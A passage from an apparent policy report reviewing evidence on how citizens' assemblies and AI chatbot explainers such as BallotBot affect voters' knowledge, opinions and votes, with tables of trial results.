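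Germann and colleagues also ran an experiment inside the public version of the tool, asking some users about their party preferences just before they saw the ranking and others just after. Among about 29,000 users, the ranking made people more willing to vote for the top party, but only by about half as much as in the survey. They suspect that paid participants read the results more carefully. If so, trials that pay participants may also overstate how much an AI explainer would help the public.

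The UK study counts a voter as better informed when her view of which parties are close to her moves towards the tool's ranking. This measure is only as good as the ranking, which depends on the choice of questions and on experts' judgements about where each party stands. If the experts misplaced a party, users would move towards the error, and the study would count them as better informed.

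## What citizens' assemblies show about ordinary people and complex policy

The leaflets and voting tools in those experiments took people a few minutes to use. Members of a minipublic have days or months to study a subject, question experts and argue with other citizens. Their record therefore shows how ordinary people handle a technical policy when lack of time is no longer the main obstacle, and what politicians and other voters do with their conclusions.

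### The procedure and who controls it

Public bodies have used citizens' assemblies more than 600 times, according to the *Assembling an Assembly Guide* from DemocracyNext, a non-profit that promotes such assemblies. Designs vary, but most follow a similar sequence.

Members of citizens' assemblies rarely choose the question they consider. In July 2019, for example, Ireland's parliament asked an assembly for proposals to advance gender equality, according to the assembly's final report. Organisers then draw names by lot. For British Columbia's assembly, which began work in 2004, they drew one man and one woman from each of the province's 79 electoral districts and added two Indigenous members. Many organisers also adjust the draw so that members match the population in age, region and education, but the people they invite can decline.

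Participants are then briefed. For America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held in Dallas in September 2019, the organisers prepared arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, and an advisory committee of people with different views checked the material for balance. Organisers also choose the experts, usually with outside advice. Irish assemblies have an expert advisory group for this.

Members then discuss the subject in small groups, each with a moderator. In Dallas the organisers assigned people at random to groups of about 13 and trained the moderators to hide their own opinions. Each group agreed on questions and put them to panels of experts who disagreed with one another.

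Control over drafting varies more. In Oregon, members write the final text themselves. In the European Commission's citizens' panels, the organisers' staff combine the groups' proposals into a final list, which members then vote on. The Irish gender equality assembly fell in between. According to *Online Meeting*, the assembly's record of its last working weekend in April 2021, members received a draft ballot paper in advance, discussed it, agreed it block by block and voted electronically.

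Members of a citizens' assembly cast the votes, but only on the options that reached the ballot paper. In a Deliberative Poll, members fill in a confidential questionnaire, which reduces the pressure to agree with each other, and there is no drafting or group decision.

### What members learn and how their opinions change

America in One Room is one of the best-documented of these events. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, recruited 526 registered voters from its national survey panel, and 523 completed the weekend. A control group of 844 answered essentially the same questions at about the same times but received no briefing and did not join the discussions.

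In *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) examine the 26 proposals that most divided the parties. After deliberating, Republicans and Democrats were closer together on 22 of them. Republican support for admitting fewer refugees fell from 65% to 34%, and Democratic support for a government-funded savings bond for every newborn child fell from 62% to 21%. Members of each party also rated the other party 13 to 14 points more warmly on a scale from 0 to 100. The control group hardly changed.

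These are large effects for one weekend. They suggest that people can revise strong opinions after hearing the other side, and the warmer ratings are directly relevant to inclusive equality, the standard concerning how citizens regard one another. The effects are weaker evidence of reliability, because two parties can come to agree more without either becoming more accurate.

The changes in policy opinions mostly faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (2024), Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues combined the answers on the 26 proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) and measured it again ten months later.

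| Issue | Before | End of the weekend | Ten months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | 4.34 | 3.17 | 4.01 |
| Environment | 4.04 | 3.91 | 4.12 |
| Economy | 4.26 | 4.79 | 4.34 |
| Health care | 4.03 | 3.79 | 3.81 |
| Foreign policy | 3.87 | 2.87 | 3.71 |

On immigration, people had returned about 70% of the way to their original position, and on foreign policy about 85%. Compared with the control group, the effects on policy opinions seem to have disappeared. Fishkin's team replies that such a poll is meant to record what people think while the arguments are fresh. That is a good answer if officials use the results promptly, but it doesn't help a member who has to vote the following year.

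In the same follow-up, ten months later, participants were more likely than the control group to be following the election campaign and to know which parties controlled the House and the Senate. Their knowledge of party control had not improved by the end of the weekend, so they probably learned it later by paying more attention to the news.

More surprisingly, in October 2020 participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28 percentage points, compared with 4 points in the control group. The weekend may have caused some of this gap, but even beforehand, participants were better educated than the control group and about a third of a point more liberal on the policy score. The researchers adjusted for many such differences but could not adjust for those their survey did not record.

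Deliberative Polls combine information with discussion, and the two seem to have different effects. *Using a Deliberative Poll on breast cancer screening* reports a Danish event with just under 90 people, whom researchers questioned at recruitment, after a video, after the discussion and a month later. The share with a high level of knowledge rose from 1% to 56% after the video, before the discussion. But in earlier polls cited in Fishkin and Siu's article, people who received only information changed their opinions little or not at all. An AI explainer might therefore produce much of the gain in knowledge without the changes of opinion that come from meeting other people.

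### What happened to the recommendations

The British Columbia assembly studied how the province elects its legislature. After nearly a year of lessons, public hearings and discussion, its members voted 146 to 7 to recommend the single transferable vote, in which people rank candidates and each district elects several. The government had promised to introduce the change if it won 60% of the vote in a referendum and a majority in at least 60% of districts. In May 2005 it won 57% of the vote and a majority in 77 of the 79 districts, according to *You Don’t Know What You Got ‘til It’s Gone*, a political science conference paper. The proposal failed by three points, and in a second referendum in 2009 only 39% supported it.

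Many voters in 2005 knew little about the proposal. Lang (2007) reports advance polls in which only a third of the population had heard of the assembly or the referendum. Other surveys found higher awareness, but no more than about 60% knew that a referendum was coming. The ballot question described the system as "recommended by the Citizens' Assembly on Electoral Reform", and voters who had never heard of single transferable votes could use that phrase as an information shortcut. *Deliberation, information, and trust* (2009), a chapter in a book on the assembly, explains that such a shortcut might deserve trust because the members were ordinary people chosen by lot, they were well informed, and the process took account of possible conflicts of interest.

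Ireland's assembly on abortion is the usual example of success. In the assembly, 64% of members voted for access to abortion without restriction as to reasons, and in May 2018 66% of voters approved a constitutional amendment that made this possible. Glennon (2024), in *The future for citizens’ assemblies in Ireland*, calls the match striking, although the two votes were on different questions. Members voted on when abortion should be legal, while the public voted on whether parliament could legislate for it. Glennon also thinks there was already a public consensus for change. The assembly contributed more clearly by producing a detailed legal framework, which a parliamentary committee broadly endorsed and the government put before the public, so voters could see roughly what law a yes vote would bring.

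In March 2024 Irish voters rejected two amendments that had also begun in an assembly, though the amendments were not the assembly's own proposals. One would have widened the constitution's definition of the family, and about 68% voted against it. The other would have replaced a passage about women's duties in the home with one about care, and about 74% voted against it.

| | Assembly, 2021 | Parliamentary committee, 2022 | Text put to voters, 2024 |
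|---|---|---|---|
| The state's duty | Take "reasonable measures" to support care | Take "reasonable measures" to support care | "Strive to support" care |
| Care covered | In the home and the wider community | Inside and outside the home and family | Care that family members give one another |
| Families protected | Not only those based on marriage | Not only those based on marriage | Those based on marriage or "other durable relationships" |

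The full recommendations of the Citizens' Assembly called for language that "obliges" the state to act. During the campaign, people disputed whether "strive", the word in the government's proposed amendment, was weaker. Leo Varadkar, then prime minister, was not sure the assembly's wording was stronger, according to The Irish Times' *Leo Varadkar unsure Citizens' Assembly wording on carers stronger than proposed amendment* (2024). A legal analysis on Verfassungsblog (2024) concluded that the government's text would not have given carers meaningful rights, and that limiting it to families had caused great disappointment.

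Voters also had little time. According to the *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024) by Coimisiún Toghcháin, Ireland's independent electoral commission, the government approved the proposals 13 weeks before the vote and parliament passed them 44 days before it. The last information booklets reached homes in the final week. The commission now recommends at least 16 weeks between publication and polling day. Among those who voted no on the family amendment, 38% told the commission their main reason was that "durable relationships" was poorly defined.

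The commission's job was to explain the amendments, but it could not say which relationships would count as durable, because the government had proposed no legal definition and the courts would decide that later. An AI explainer could have described the existing case law at greater length than a 16-page booklet, but it could not have said which relationships would count either.

Ipsos B&A's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024) covered 3,557 people leaving polling stations. Only 14% said they fully understood the issues, and about 47% knew that there had been a citizens' assembly. People who voted No seem to have refused the interview more often, since they made up only 57% of the sample on the family question. Even with that weakness, the survey makes it doubtful that most voters were judging the assembly's work. We do not know whether the assembly's own wording would have passed.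 Some opponents saw no need for any change, and a stronger duty on the state might have led other people to vote No because they worried about its cost. An experiment showing the assembly's wording and the referendum wording to randomly chosen voters could have helped to settle this.

France's Citizens' Convention for the Climate had a less clear-cut outcome. Between October 2019 and June 2020, 150 people chosen by lot worked out how France could cut its greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 in a socially fair way. President Emmanuel Macron had promised that, "without filter", he would put their proposals to parliament or a referendum, or turn them directly into regulations. They made 149 proposals, and he immediately rejected three, including a tax on large dividends and a lower motorway speed limit.

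The government later counted about 100 proposals as wholly or partly adopted. Reporterre, an environmental news site, found in 2021 that only about 10% had survived unchanged. These counts can both be accurate, because the government's includes weakened proposals and Reporterre's does not. For example, the convention wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train took under four hours, but the 2021 law set the limit at two and a half. In February 2021 the members gave the government's handling of their proposals an average of 3.3 out of 10.

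Counting proposals is a poor test because it gives a minor rule on advertising the same weight as a major one on home insulation. A better test would compare the emissions cuts expected from the original proposals with those expected from the laws as passed. A government could also publish the original and final texts side by side, with a reason for each change. That would make it much easier for citizens to hold ministers to account for weakening a proposal.

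### Oregon's panel as a human explainer

Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review does much the same job as an AI explainer. A panel of 20 to 24 registered voters, chosen by lot and matched to the electorate, spends four or five days on one ballot measure. The panelists question neutral experts and campaigners from both sides, then write a single page with the most important facts and the strongest accurate arguments for and against. The state prints this page in the official pamphlet that goes to every registered voter.

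Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, argues that following the panel is a better shortcut than following a party label, because the panelists are people like the reader who have studied the measure. The panel also meets Lupia's conditions for trust unusually well. Its members know the subject after several days of questions, they probably share many voters' interests because they were chosen by lottery, and opposing campaigners can challenge each other's false claims on the spot.

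Gastil, Ársælsson and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative panels as a source of public knowledge*, tested whether voters learn from reading the panel's page. They pooled experiments on 13 reviews in five states between 2010 and 2018, with 10,872 voters. In the month before each election, they randomly varied what voters read, then asked whether claims about the measure were true. Voters who had seen the panel's page answered correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 44% for those who had not. Elsewhere the article reports a gain of about 10 points, so the exact size is uncertain, but the gain was positive for 12 of the 13 reviews.

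The comparison with official guides matters more for AI explainers, because many voters already have a guide.

| What voters read | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Official guide only | 44% |
| Panel's page only | 50% |
| Official guide only (a partly different set of measures) | 49% |
| Official guide and panel's page | 60% |

People learned somewhat more from one page written by a panel of two dozen ordinary voters than from the state's own guide. Gastil's team suggests that officials often write in technical language and are so careful to be neutral that they leave out what matters for the decision. An AI explainer needs to teach people more than both the guide and the panel's page, and so far there is more evidence for the panel's page than for AI explainers.

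Democrats and Republicans learned about equally from the page. People with more faith in public discussion learned more, but those with less faith also learned. Readers were significantly less accurate than non-readers on three of the 69 claims with enough data to test, although none of these differences remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

Reading the page can also affect votes. *Assessing the Electoral Impact of the 2010 Oregon Citizens' Initiative Review* (2018) found in an online experiment that one of that year's statements changed how people intended to vote, though a telephone survey gave more mixed results. None of this shows that people remember what they learned, because the pooled experiments tested their knowledge in the same survey where they read the page.

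Trust in the page is moderate. In one set of surveys, 35% of Oregon voters trusted it a lot or completely and 54% trusted it a little, about the same as for the official summaries. Awareness of the reviews rose from 43% of voters in 2010 to 54% in 2014. These awareness figures are probably too high. *The Citizens’ Initiative Review*, a presentation to the state legislature, reports response rates of 4% to 9% for the telephone surveys, and people who agree to a long call about politics tend to follow politics.

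A panel also takes most of a week to cover one measure and cannot answer a reader's follow-up questions. A chatbot can explain a measure and answer questions in seconds, but people with opposing interests have not cross-examined its sources before it replies. To combine the two, a chatbot could answer questions from a page that a panel has written and checked.

### Steering by experts and organisers

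Whoever chooses the witnesses and writes the briefing could push members towards a conclusion, and members may not notice because they usually know less about the subject than the organisers. In America in One Room, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had tried to influence the group. This is good evidence against obvious attempts at influence, but a skilful moderator could influence a group and get the same rating.

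The pattern of opinion changes is somewhat more reassuring. On average, participants moved left on immigration and foreign policy but right on the economy, which is unlikely to be what organisers would want if they were trying to push opinion in one direction on every issue. The briefing may still have leaned in different directions on different subjects.

Experiments provide a better test. Mikko Leino and colleagues (2022) varied the expert hearings in a 2021 Finnish online minipublic on Covid-19 restrictions. Neither the experts' field nor the order in which they spoke systematically affected members' opinions. Members could question the experts, which may have protected them from such effects. But the organisers chose all the experts members heard, so the study could not show what would have happened if an important point of view had been missing.

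Witnesses can also influence members through the role they play. In a 2020 study of three Scottish citizens' juries on wind farms, Jennifer Roberts and colleagues distinguished witnesses who provide information from those who argue for a side. A member who mistakes an advocate for a neutral scientist will give the advocate's evidence too much weight. Organisers can reduce this risk by labelling witnesses clearly, letting both sides nominate some of them and allowing members to call others. Publishing the invitations and refusals would also let outsiders see who was missing.

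### Volunteers and the people who refuse

Invitations sent by lottery reach a fair sample of the public, but the people who accept may differ from those who refuse. For a study published in 2017, Vincent Jacquet interviewed Belgians who had turned down such invitations. Some were busy, disliked public meetings or felt unqualified, while others thought politics was rotten or that the event would change nothing. If people with little faith in politics stay away, a minipublic will probably make the public look more trusting than it is.

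Organisers can correct for part of this. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, they invited 30,000 households, and roughly 6% responded. From those, they chose 108 members who matched the population on age, education, where they lived and how worried they were about climate change, and they paid the members. But matching works only for traits that organisers measure. Two people with the same age, schooling and level of concern may still differ in how willing they are to change their minds.

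Refusals to join minipublics should also be judged against participation in ordinary politics, where the well-off and educated already take part most. Michael Neblo and colleagues found in 2010 that Americans less involved in conventional politics, including younger and lower-income people, were often more willing to deliberate. So even an unrepresentative minipublic may represent the public better than a typical council hearing.

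### Getting the learning to everyone else

The 523 people in Dallas were a tiny fraction of the American electorate, and the great majority of voters learned nothing from them. If the rest of the public simply adopts a panel's conclusion, most citizens have still not judged the policy, which is Lafont's objection to blind deference. Experience in British Columbia and Ireland suggests that many voters may never even hear that an assembly took place.

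Oregon offers the best reply so far because its panel sends voters reasons along with its findings, in a pamphlet they already receive. Voters can check the panel's arguments against their own priorities instead of copying a recommendation. According to Gastil and his co-authors, more than 40% of Oregon voters seek out the panel's page when it appears in the pamphlet. But more than half of voters do not, and the page's average effect on readers was small by the usual statistical standards.

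Another reply is to let far more people take part. NORC's *America in One Room* describes later online events with more than 900 people in 2021 and 582 in 2023, which saved the cost of flights and hotels. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues consider whether automated moderation could extend such discussions beyond small samples. Even an event a hundred times the size of the one in Dallas would reach only about 50,000 people, so most voters would still benefit mainly from a written summary.

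### Assemblies on AI policy

Organisers have begun to apply these methods to AI, but few events have tested whether citizens can choose between detailed regulations. In October 2023 the technology company Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran a Deliberative Poll on chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. After discussion, majorities accepted that chatbots could behave in human-like ways and use people's past conversations, provided that users knew about it. These answers are useful evidence of what people value, but Meta commissioned the event and had a commercial interest in the subject. The questions were also mostly about how a product should behave, and participants did not have to decide who should test frontier models or who should pay when one causes harm.

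A Belgian assembly dealt more directly with public policy. In early 2024, 60 people chosen by lot met over three weekends to discuss what the European Union should do about AI. Their report set out broad priorities, such as education and human control, and left officials to turn them into rules. This fits Christiano's division between citizens who choose aims and experts who find means. The assembly therefore avoided the choice that makes the American bills hard to judge, which is largely a choice of means.

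More assemblies may follow. Connected by Data's *A Citizens' Track on AI Governance* is a campaign to bring community assemblies into international talks on AI, and in September 2026 its supporters were still designing a toolkit for running them. A panel on the Oregon model could be a harder test. Two dozen citizens could spend five days questioning AI companies, safety researchers and Commerce Department staff about the three frontier AI bills, then write a page on how the bills differ. Researchers could give the page to a random sample of voters and check a month later whether those voters could tell the MONITOR Act's approval requirement from the SAFE AI Act's government evaluators. The panel would probably have to meet again whenever Congress substantially rewrote a bill.

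## Trials of AI explainers: what people learn and what they keep

The most detailed test of what voters learn from an AI explainer took place in California in October 2024 and covered three ballot measures, including Proposition 33.

### BallotBot and the official guide

Ash and colleagues ran the trial with the same 1,463 voters they asked about the official guide, and randomly assigned each voter to one of three measures. Proposition 32 would have raised the minimum wage to $18 an hour, Proposition 33 concerned rent control, and Proposition 36 increased penalties for some drug and theft crimes. Half of the voters received the official guide's pages on their measure, and the other half received BallotBot, a chatbot that drew its answers from those pages.

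BallotBot ran on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, and used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model answers from a fixed set of documents. Typically, software cuts a document into short passages. When a user asks a question, the software finds the passages closest to it in meaning and passes them to the model, which uses them to write an answer. If a voter asks whether Proposition 33 would cancel her city's existing rent law, the model should receive the passage explaining that existing local laws would still apply.

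The model therefore depends much less on what it learned in training. But it still writes the answer in its own words, so it can overstate a passage, and it cannot use a passage that the search missed. BallotBot gave no answer in about 11% of exchanges, often because it had found no relevant information.

A sample conversation that Ash and colleagues published contains a small overstatement of this kind. The user asked whether lawmakers had considered the job losses that Proposition 32 might cause, and BallotBot replied that lawmakers and analysts had. But it cited only the opponents' arguments and the Legislative Analyst's estimate that the number of jobs would change by less than 0.25 per cent.

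Participants answered five multiple-choice questions with the guide or the chatbot open, and earned 20 cents for each correct answer. Two questions were basic, with answers in the first page or two of the guide. The other three were "in-depth", meaning their answers came later. One of these asked what fraction of Californians already lived in places with local rent control.

| | Guide | BallotBot |
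|---|---|---|
| Basic questions answered correctly | 82.1% | 81.2% |
| In-depth questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Questions answered correctly a week later, with neither source | 66.2% | 65.9% |
| Said they had voted on the measure | 85.0% | 84.3% |

Only the difference on in-depth questions is statistically significant. Ash and colleagues describe it as an 18% improvement, which is a gain of 13.7 percentage points. BallotBot probably didn't help with the basic questions because guide readers could find those answers almost immediately.

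The gain is large, but the test was open-book. About 35% of the messages sent to BallotBot were quiz questions copied and pasted. The trial therefore shows that a chatbot can find answers in a document more reliably than people skimming it, which is useful but isn't the same as understanding the measure. The answer key was also sometimes doubtful. One question asked how the minimum wage would affect small businesses and local communities "according to Proposition 32". The key counted benefits to the local economy as correct and harm to small businesses as wrong, although the two campaigns disagreed about this.

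Participants also rated how certain they were of each answer. On the in-depth questions, confident mistakes fell from 24.8% to 11.2% on the researchers' measure. (The first figure is slightly higher than the share of wrong answers, so the two measures can't be on the same scale.) Mistakes of all kinds fell by 56% and confident mistakes by 55%, so people who got a question wrong were about as likely to feel sure of their answer whichever source they had used. Ash and colleagues' conclusion that BallotBot made people better judges of their own performance therefore seems too generous.

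Downs's theory predicts that people will look for more information when doing so takes less effort. The researchers measured this effort by asking people how much money they would want for answering one more question. On average, BallotBot did not change that amount. Among people who knew little about the measure beforehand, it lowered the amount by about 6 cents, from 47 cents, but only if they had seen their quiz score. People may need some evidence that a chatbot has helped them before they think it saves them effort.

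BallotBot users were also more curious. At the end of the survey, 11.6% of them opened information about another measure, compared with 6.8% of guide readers. BallotBot users spent 44 seconds looking for the answer to a question they had written themselves, compared with 25 seconds for guide readers, but they were no more likely to find it.

### A week later

Six days after the first survey, the researchers invited everyone to a second one, and 1,169 people took part. They answered three questions from the same pool, this time without the guide or the chatbot, and the two groups did equally well. On in-depth questions, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the BallotBot users' lead was about 3.6 points, so at least about three-quarters of their original advantage had disappeared.

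The second survey shows only that people retained no more from the chatbot than from the guide. They may still have remembered some of what they learned. The trial had no group that received neither source, and nobody took the quiz before reading, so we can't tell whether the two groups learned a lot or hardly anything.

Participants also wrote a short explanation of how they meant to vote, which GPT-4 rated for quality from 1 to 10. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of two human judges on a sample. Guide readers averaged 4.96 and BallotBot users scored 0.17 lower, a difference that could be due to chance.

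Both groups could keep using their source between the surveys. People who returned to BallotBot scored 9 points higher on the second quiz than other BallotBot users, but did not write significantly better explanations. People who returned to the guide wrote better explanations, by 0.8 points out of 10, but did not score significantly higher on the quiz. Only about 100 people in each group returned, and they chose to do so. Those who returned to BallotBot were older than the others and much less likely to be Republicans. These results are therefore weak evidence that chatbots teach facts and documents teach reasoning.

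After the election, 913 people reported whether and how they had voted. BallotBot had no detectable effect on turnout. Its effect on votes is very uncertain, though the paper describes it as "null". BallotBot raised the yes vote on Proposition 33 by an estimated 8.6 points, but with only 218 voters the true effect could be anything from a 5-point fall to a 22-point rise. All three estimated effects on the yes vote are positive and average about 6 points, which could still be chance. The trial can't rule out an effect big enough to change a result as close as that of Proposition 32, which failed with 49% of the vote.

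### Chatbots and search engines

Without a chatbot, many voters with a question would look it up online, so a search engine is a more realistic comparison than a voter guide. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports trials in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compared chatbots with search engines. The trials included 2,858 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, 1,147 people rated 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy, half of them true and half false. They then researched two of the four topics with either a search engine or a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and rated the statements again.

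Chatbot users and search users both came to believe true statements more and false ones less, mainly on the topics they had researched, and by nearly the same amount. Chatbot users took 17.9 minutes on average and search users took 19.8.

The data don't quite support "as effectively". On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, doing research improved people's beliefs by 0.26, and the estimated difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbots could therefore be worse than search by about a third of the learning effect, or better by half of it. The interval extends past 0.05 in both directions, which Luettgau and colleagues had set as the limit for a negligible difference. Serious harm to public knowledge is unlikely, but a moderate difference is still possible.

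In a second trial, the researchers told GPT-4o to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Neither instruction left people with detectably less accurate beliefs than the ordinary version did. This is reassuring, though the sessions were short. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* did not track long-term effects, so these trials provide no evidence about whether people retain what they learn.

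American results are similar. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned people to ChatGPT, Google or no help in two nationally representative experiments, one about crime rates and one about vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no help and were confident in what they had learned, but they did not differ substantially from Google users on either measure. However, people who engaged directly with ChatGPT understood their material better than Google users did.

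*Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps* reports a less favourable result from an experiment with 922 people in the United States and India. Those who used GPT-4o to find news reported learning more, but they were worse at recognising misinformation, especially when they used it as a chatbot. GPT-4o also retrieved less relevant and more controversial articles than Google News did. Those articles may explain why people were worse at recognising misinformation better than the chat format does. If so, a chatbot's effect depends heavily on the quality of its sources, and BallotBot's were unusually good.

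### Chatbots that give voting advice

In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting*, Zhu, Kempermann and colleagues (2025) point out that complex language and rigid presentation make conventional voting advice applications less useful to less sophisticated voters. A chatbot can explain a difficult term or discuss only the issues a user cares about.

Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and her colleagues built such a chatbot using party platforms, speeches and voter guides. They tested it in three experiments with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who had no party affiliation. According to a university news article by Macdonald (2026), people's knowledge of where the parties stood improved by about 13 percentage points on issues they had named as important, but by only about 4 points on other issues. A drawback of personalised explanations is that a voter who asks only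 about rent will learn little about a party's plans for schools, a subject they would at least come across when leafing through a printed guide.

Knowing more had little effect on which party people preferred. *Chatbot-Driven Voting Aid Applications Increase Knowledge about Party Positions* (2025), an early version of the paper, likewise reports weaker effects on votes and opinions of the parties than on knowledge. Sevi suggests American politics may be too polarised for young people to want to support a party, and expects the result could be different in Canada. Participants may also have learned accurately that neither party suited them.

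A Stanford University team tested more directly whether voters choose candidates who share their views. It built an AI voter guide on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia, and tested it with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 elections. The comparison group used whatever election information they preferred. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* reports that people who used the guide chose candidates closer to their own policy preferences, expressed less hostility towards the other party, and were more likely to say they would vote.

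The match between preferences and candidates is a better measure of useful knowledge than a quiz score, because it shows whether people can apply what they learn. But the team's summary does not give the size of the effect, and the measure depends on an accurate record of each candidate's positions. Participants also rated the AI guide as accurate and unbiased, but those ratings measure their trust in the guide rather than its accuracy.

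### Feeling informed

*In Pursuit of Informed Voters* (Kamoen, Liebrecht and van Lieshout, 2026) reports three Dutch experiments in which trust and knowledge did not change together. The researchers copied StemWijzer, a popular Dutch voting tool with 30 policy statements, and added a chatbot to one version. Users could press a button to see the meaning of a term, the current situation or the arguments on each side, or they could type a question. AI software interpreted the typed questions, but people had written all the answers in advance.

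The first study tested 93 students in a laboratory before the 2023 Dutch election. Chatbot users rated their knowledge at 4.7 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for users of the plain tool. The gap was larger in how well informed they felt for the election, at 4.8 against 3.7. But chatbot users correctly judged an average of 3.1 of seven factual statements about the issues, compared with 3.0 for the others.

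For the second study, the researchers recruited 144 people in places such as hairdressers, tattoo shops and municipal buildings. Again, chatbot users thought they knew more but did not know detectably more. The pattern was the same among people with little education or interest in politics.

These samples are small, and the first study could have missed a real gain of about half a question out of seven. An earlier experiment by two of the same researchers did find a factual gain. Students using the chatbot also skipped or gave neutral answers to fewer statements (13.6% compared with 18.8%), which is at least one practical benefit. Still, the results are worrying for popular oversight, because people who wrongly feel well informed are less likely to check an answer.

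### Whether the conversation itself helps

The plain version of the Dutch tool offered no explanations, so the chatbot's advantage could have come from the information or from the chat format. In their third study, with 159 people before the 2024 European election, Kamoen and colleagues compared the chatbot with a version that offered the same explanations through ordinary web buttons and links. The two tools did equally well on every measure of knowledge and satisfaction. People opened most kinds of explanation two or three times as often with the ordinary buttons. Chatbot users typed questions for only about 1% of the statements, and the chatbot answered 27.5% of those questions correctly. A current language model would surely answer more questions correctly, but that would not help people who don't ask any.

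*AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) compared the formats in a much larger trial. In the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election, American voters either read an AI-written article warning them about false rumours of election fraud or discussed the same content with a chatbot. A control group received AI-written material on other subjects. Of the 5,432 participants, 4,385 answered a second survey one to three weeks later.

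Both formats reduced belief in the rumours, and some of the effect remained in the second survey. The article did about as well as the chatbot, but only a tenth of participants received articles, so the comparison could have missed a small difference. These results suggest that people can retain something from AI-written explanations, at least compared with people who received unrelated material. The BallotBot trial used a harder comparison, with people who had read the same facts in another form.

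What users do during a conversation may matter more than the format. In *Learning Through Dialogue*, Furniturewala, Yeo and Jaidka (2026) analysed 397 conversations between 152 people in the United States and India and Meta's Llama 3.1 model. They gave the chatbot news articles to work from and instructed it to act as a tutor, helping people weigh the evidence rather than simply giving them the answers. Participants took the same test of knowledge and confidence before and after.

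People tended to learn more when more of the chatbot's text consisted of explanation, but only to the extent that they were thinking actively themselves. The researchers judged this from participants' wording, such as words that express causes, doubts and distinctions. Longer conversations mainly helped people who reflected on the subject and already felt able to understand politics. Confidence also increased with the amount of explanation, even after the researchers accounted for how much insight people expressed.

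This could explain the Dutch results, since a good explanation can make people feel informed without much effort. But Furniturewala and colleagues did not randomly assign people to think harder, so quick learners may simply have written more thoughtful messages. A better test would give some users a chatbot that asks them to explain a measure back in their own words. *CivicChats* describes a new voting tool with a similar feature, discussion modes in which the chatbot questions the user's position and reasoning.

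### Shallow learning and lost practice

Two lines of research outside politics suggest that easy answers can be bad for learning. In one, published in 2025, Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 people. Participants learned about everyday subjects, such as planting a vegetable garden, from AI summaries or ordinary web links, then wrote advice for someone else. *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*, in Science News Explores, reports that people who searched the web developed deeper knowledge. Those who read AI summaries wrote shorter and less original advice, even when both sources gave the same basic facts. Melumad and Yun think that people learn more when they have to find and combine the information themselves.

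Writing advice is similar to explaining a vote, so the result probably carries over to politics to some extent. BallotBot users wrote slightly worse explanations than guide readers did, but the difference could be due to chance. Voters also have opponents, unlike gardeners, so a search on rent control will probably turn up landlords and tenants arguing with each other, while a single summary may hide how much they disagree.

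The other worry is that people who rely on AI help will do worse once it is gone. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 Turkish high school students in a study published in 2025. Students who practised mathematics with a chatbot based on GPT-4 scored 48% higher on the practice problems than students without one, but 17% lower on a later exam without AI. A second version, which gave hints written by teachers instead of full answers, improved practice scores even more and largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

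Many BallotBot users pasted in their questions much as a student might paste in a maths problem, yet a week later they did no worse than people who had read the guide. The maths students missed practice they needed to build a skill, whereas the voters were mostly looking up facts. The closest political equivalent is the skill of judging campaign claims. One short session is unlikely to damage that skill, but nobody has tested the effect of years of reliance.

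Education research as a whole is more encouraging. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025, which associate language models with moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge. But people's feelings are again a poor guide to how much they have learned. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported being more mentally engaged but scored lower than students who used traditional methods.

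### The political trials compared

The size of the benefit depends heavily on what the comparison group had.

| Trial | Comparison | AI system | Result | Later test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash and colleagues | Official guide | GPT-4o mini with the guide | 13.7 points more on in-depth questions, no gain on basic ones | No difference after about a week |
| Luettgau and colleagues | Internet search | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5, Mistral | No detectable difference in accuracy of beliefs | None |
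| Taylor and Richey | Google, or no help | ChatGPT | More learning than with no help, about the same as Google | None reported |
| Sevi's team, in Macdonald | Not specified | Language model with party documents | About 13 points more on users' own issues, 4 on others | None reported |
| Kamoen and colleagues, studies 1 and 2 | Voting tool without explanations | Chatbot with human-written answers | Higher perceived knowledge, no detectable factual gain | None |
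| Kamoen and colleagues, study 3 | Voting tool with clickable explanations | Chatbot with human-written answers | No detectable difference in knowledge | None |
| Stanford Impact Labs | Voters' preferred source | AI guide with Ballotpedia data | Closer match between policy views and candidates | None reported |
| Linegar and colleagues | Unrelated AI-written material | AI-written article or chatbot | Less belief in election rumours | Still lower after one to three weeks |

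In trials, people learned more with chatbots than with no help or with a long official document they had to skim, but chatbots have shown no clear advantage over a search engine or a well-designed web page. Chatbots may still inform more people if voters who would never open a guide are willing to ask a chatbot. These trials can't measure that, because the researchers recruited people and gave them a tool to use.

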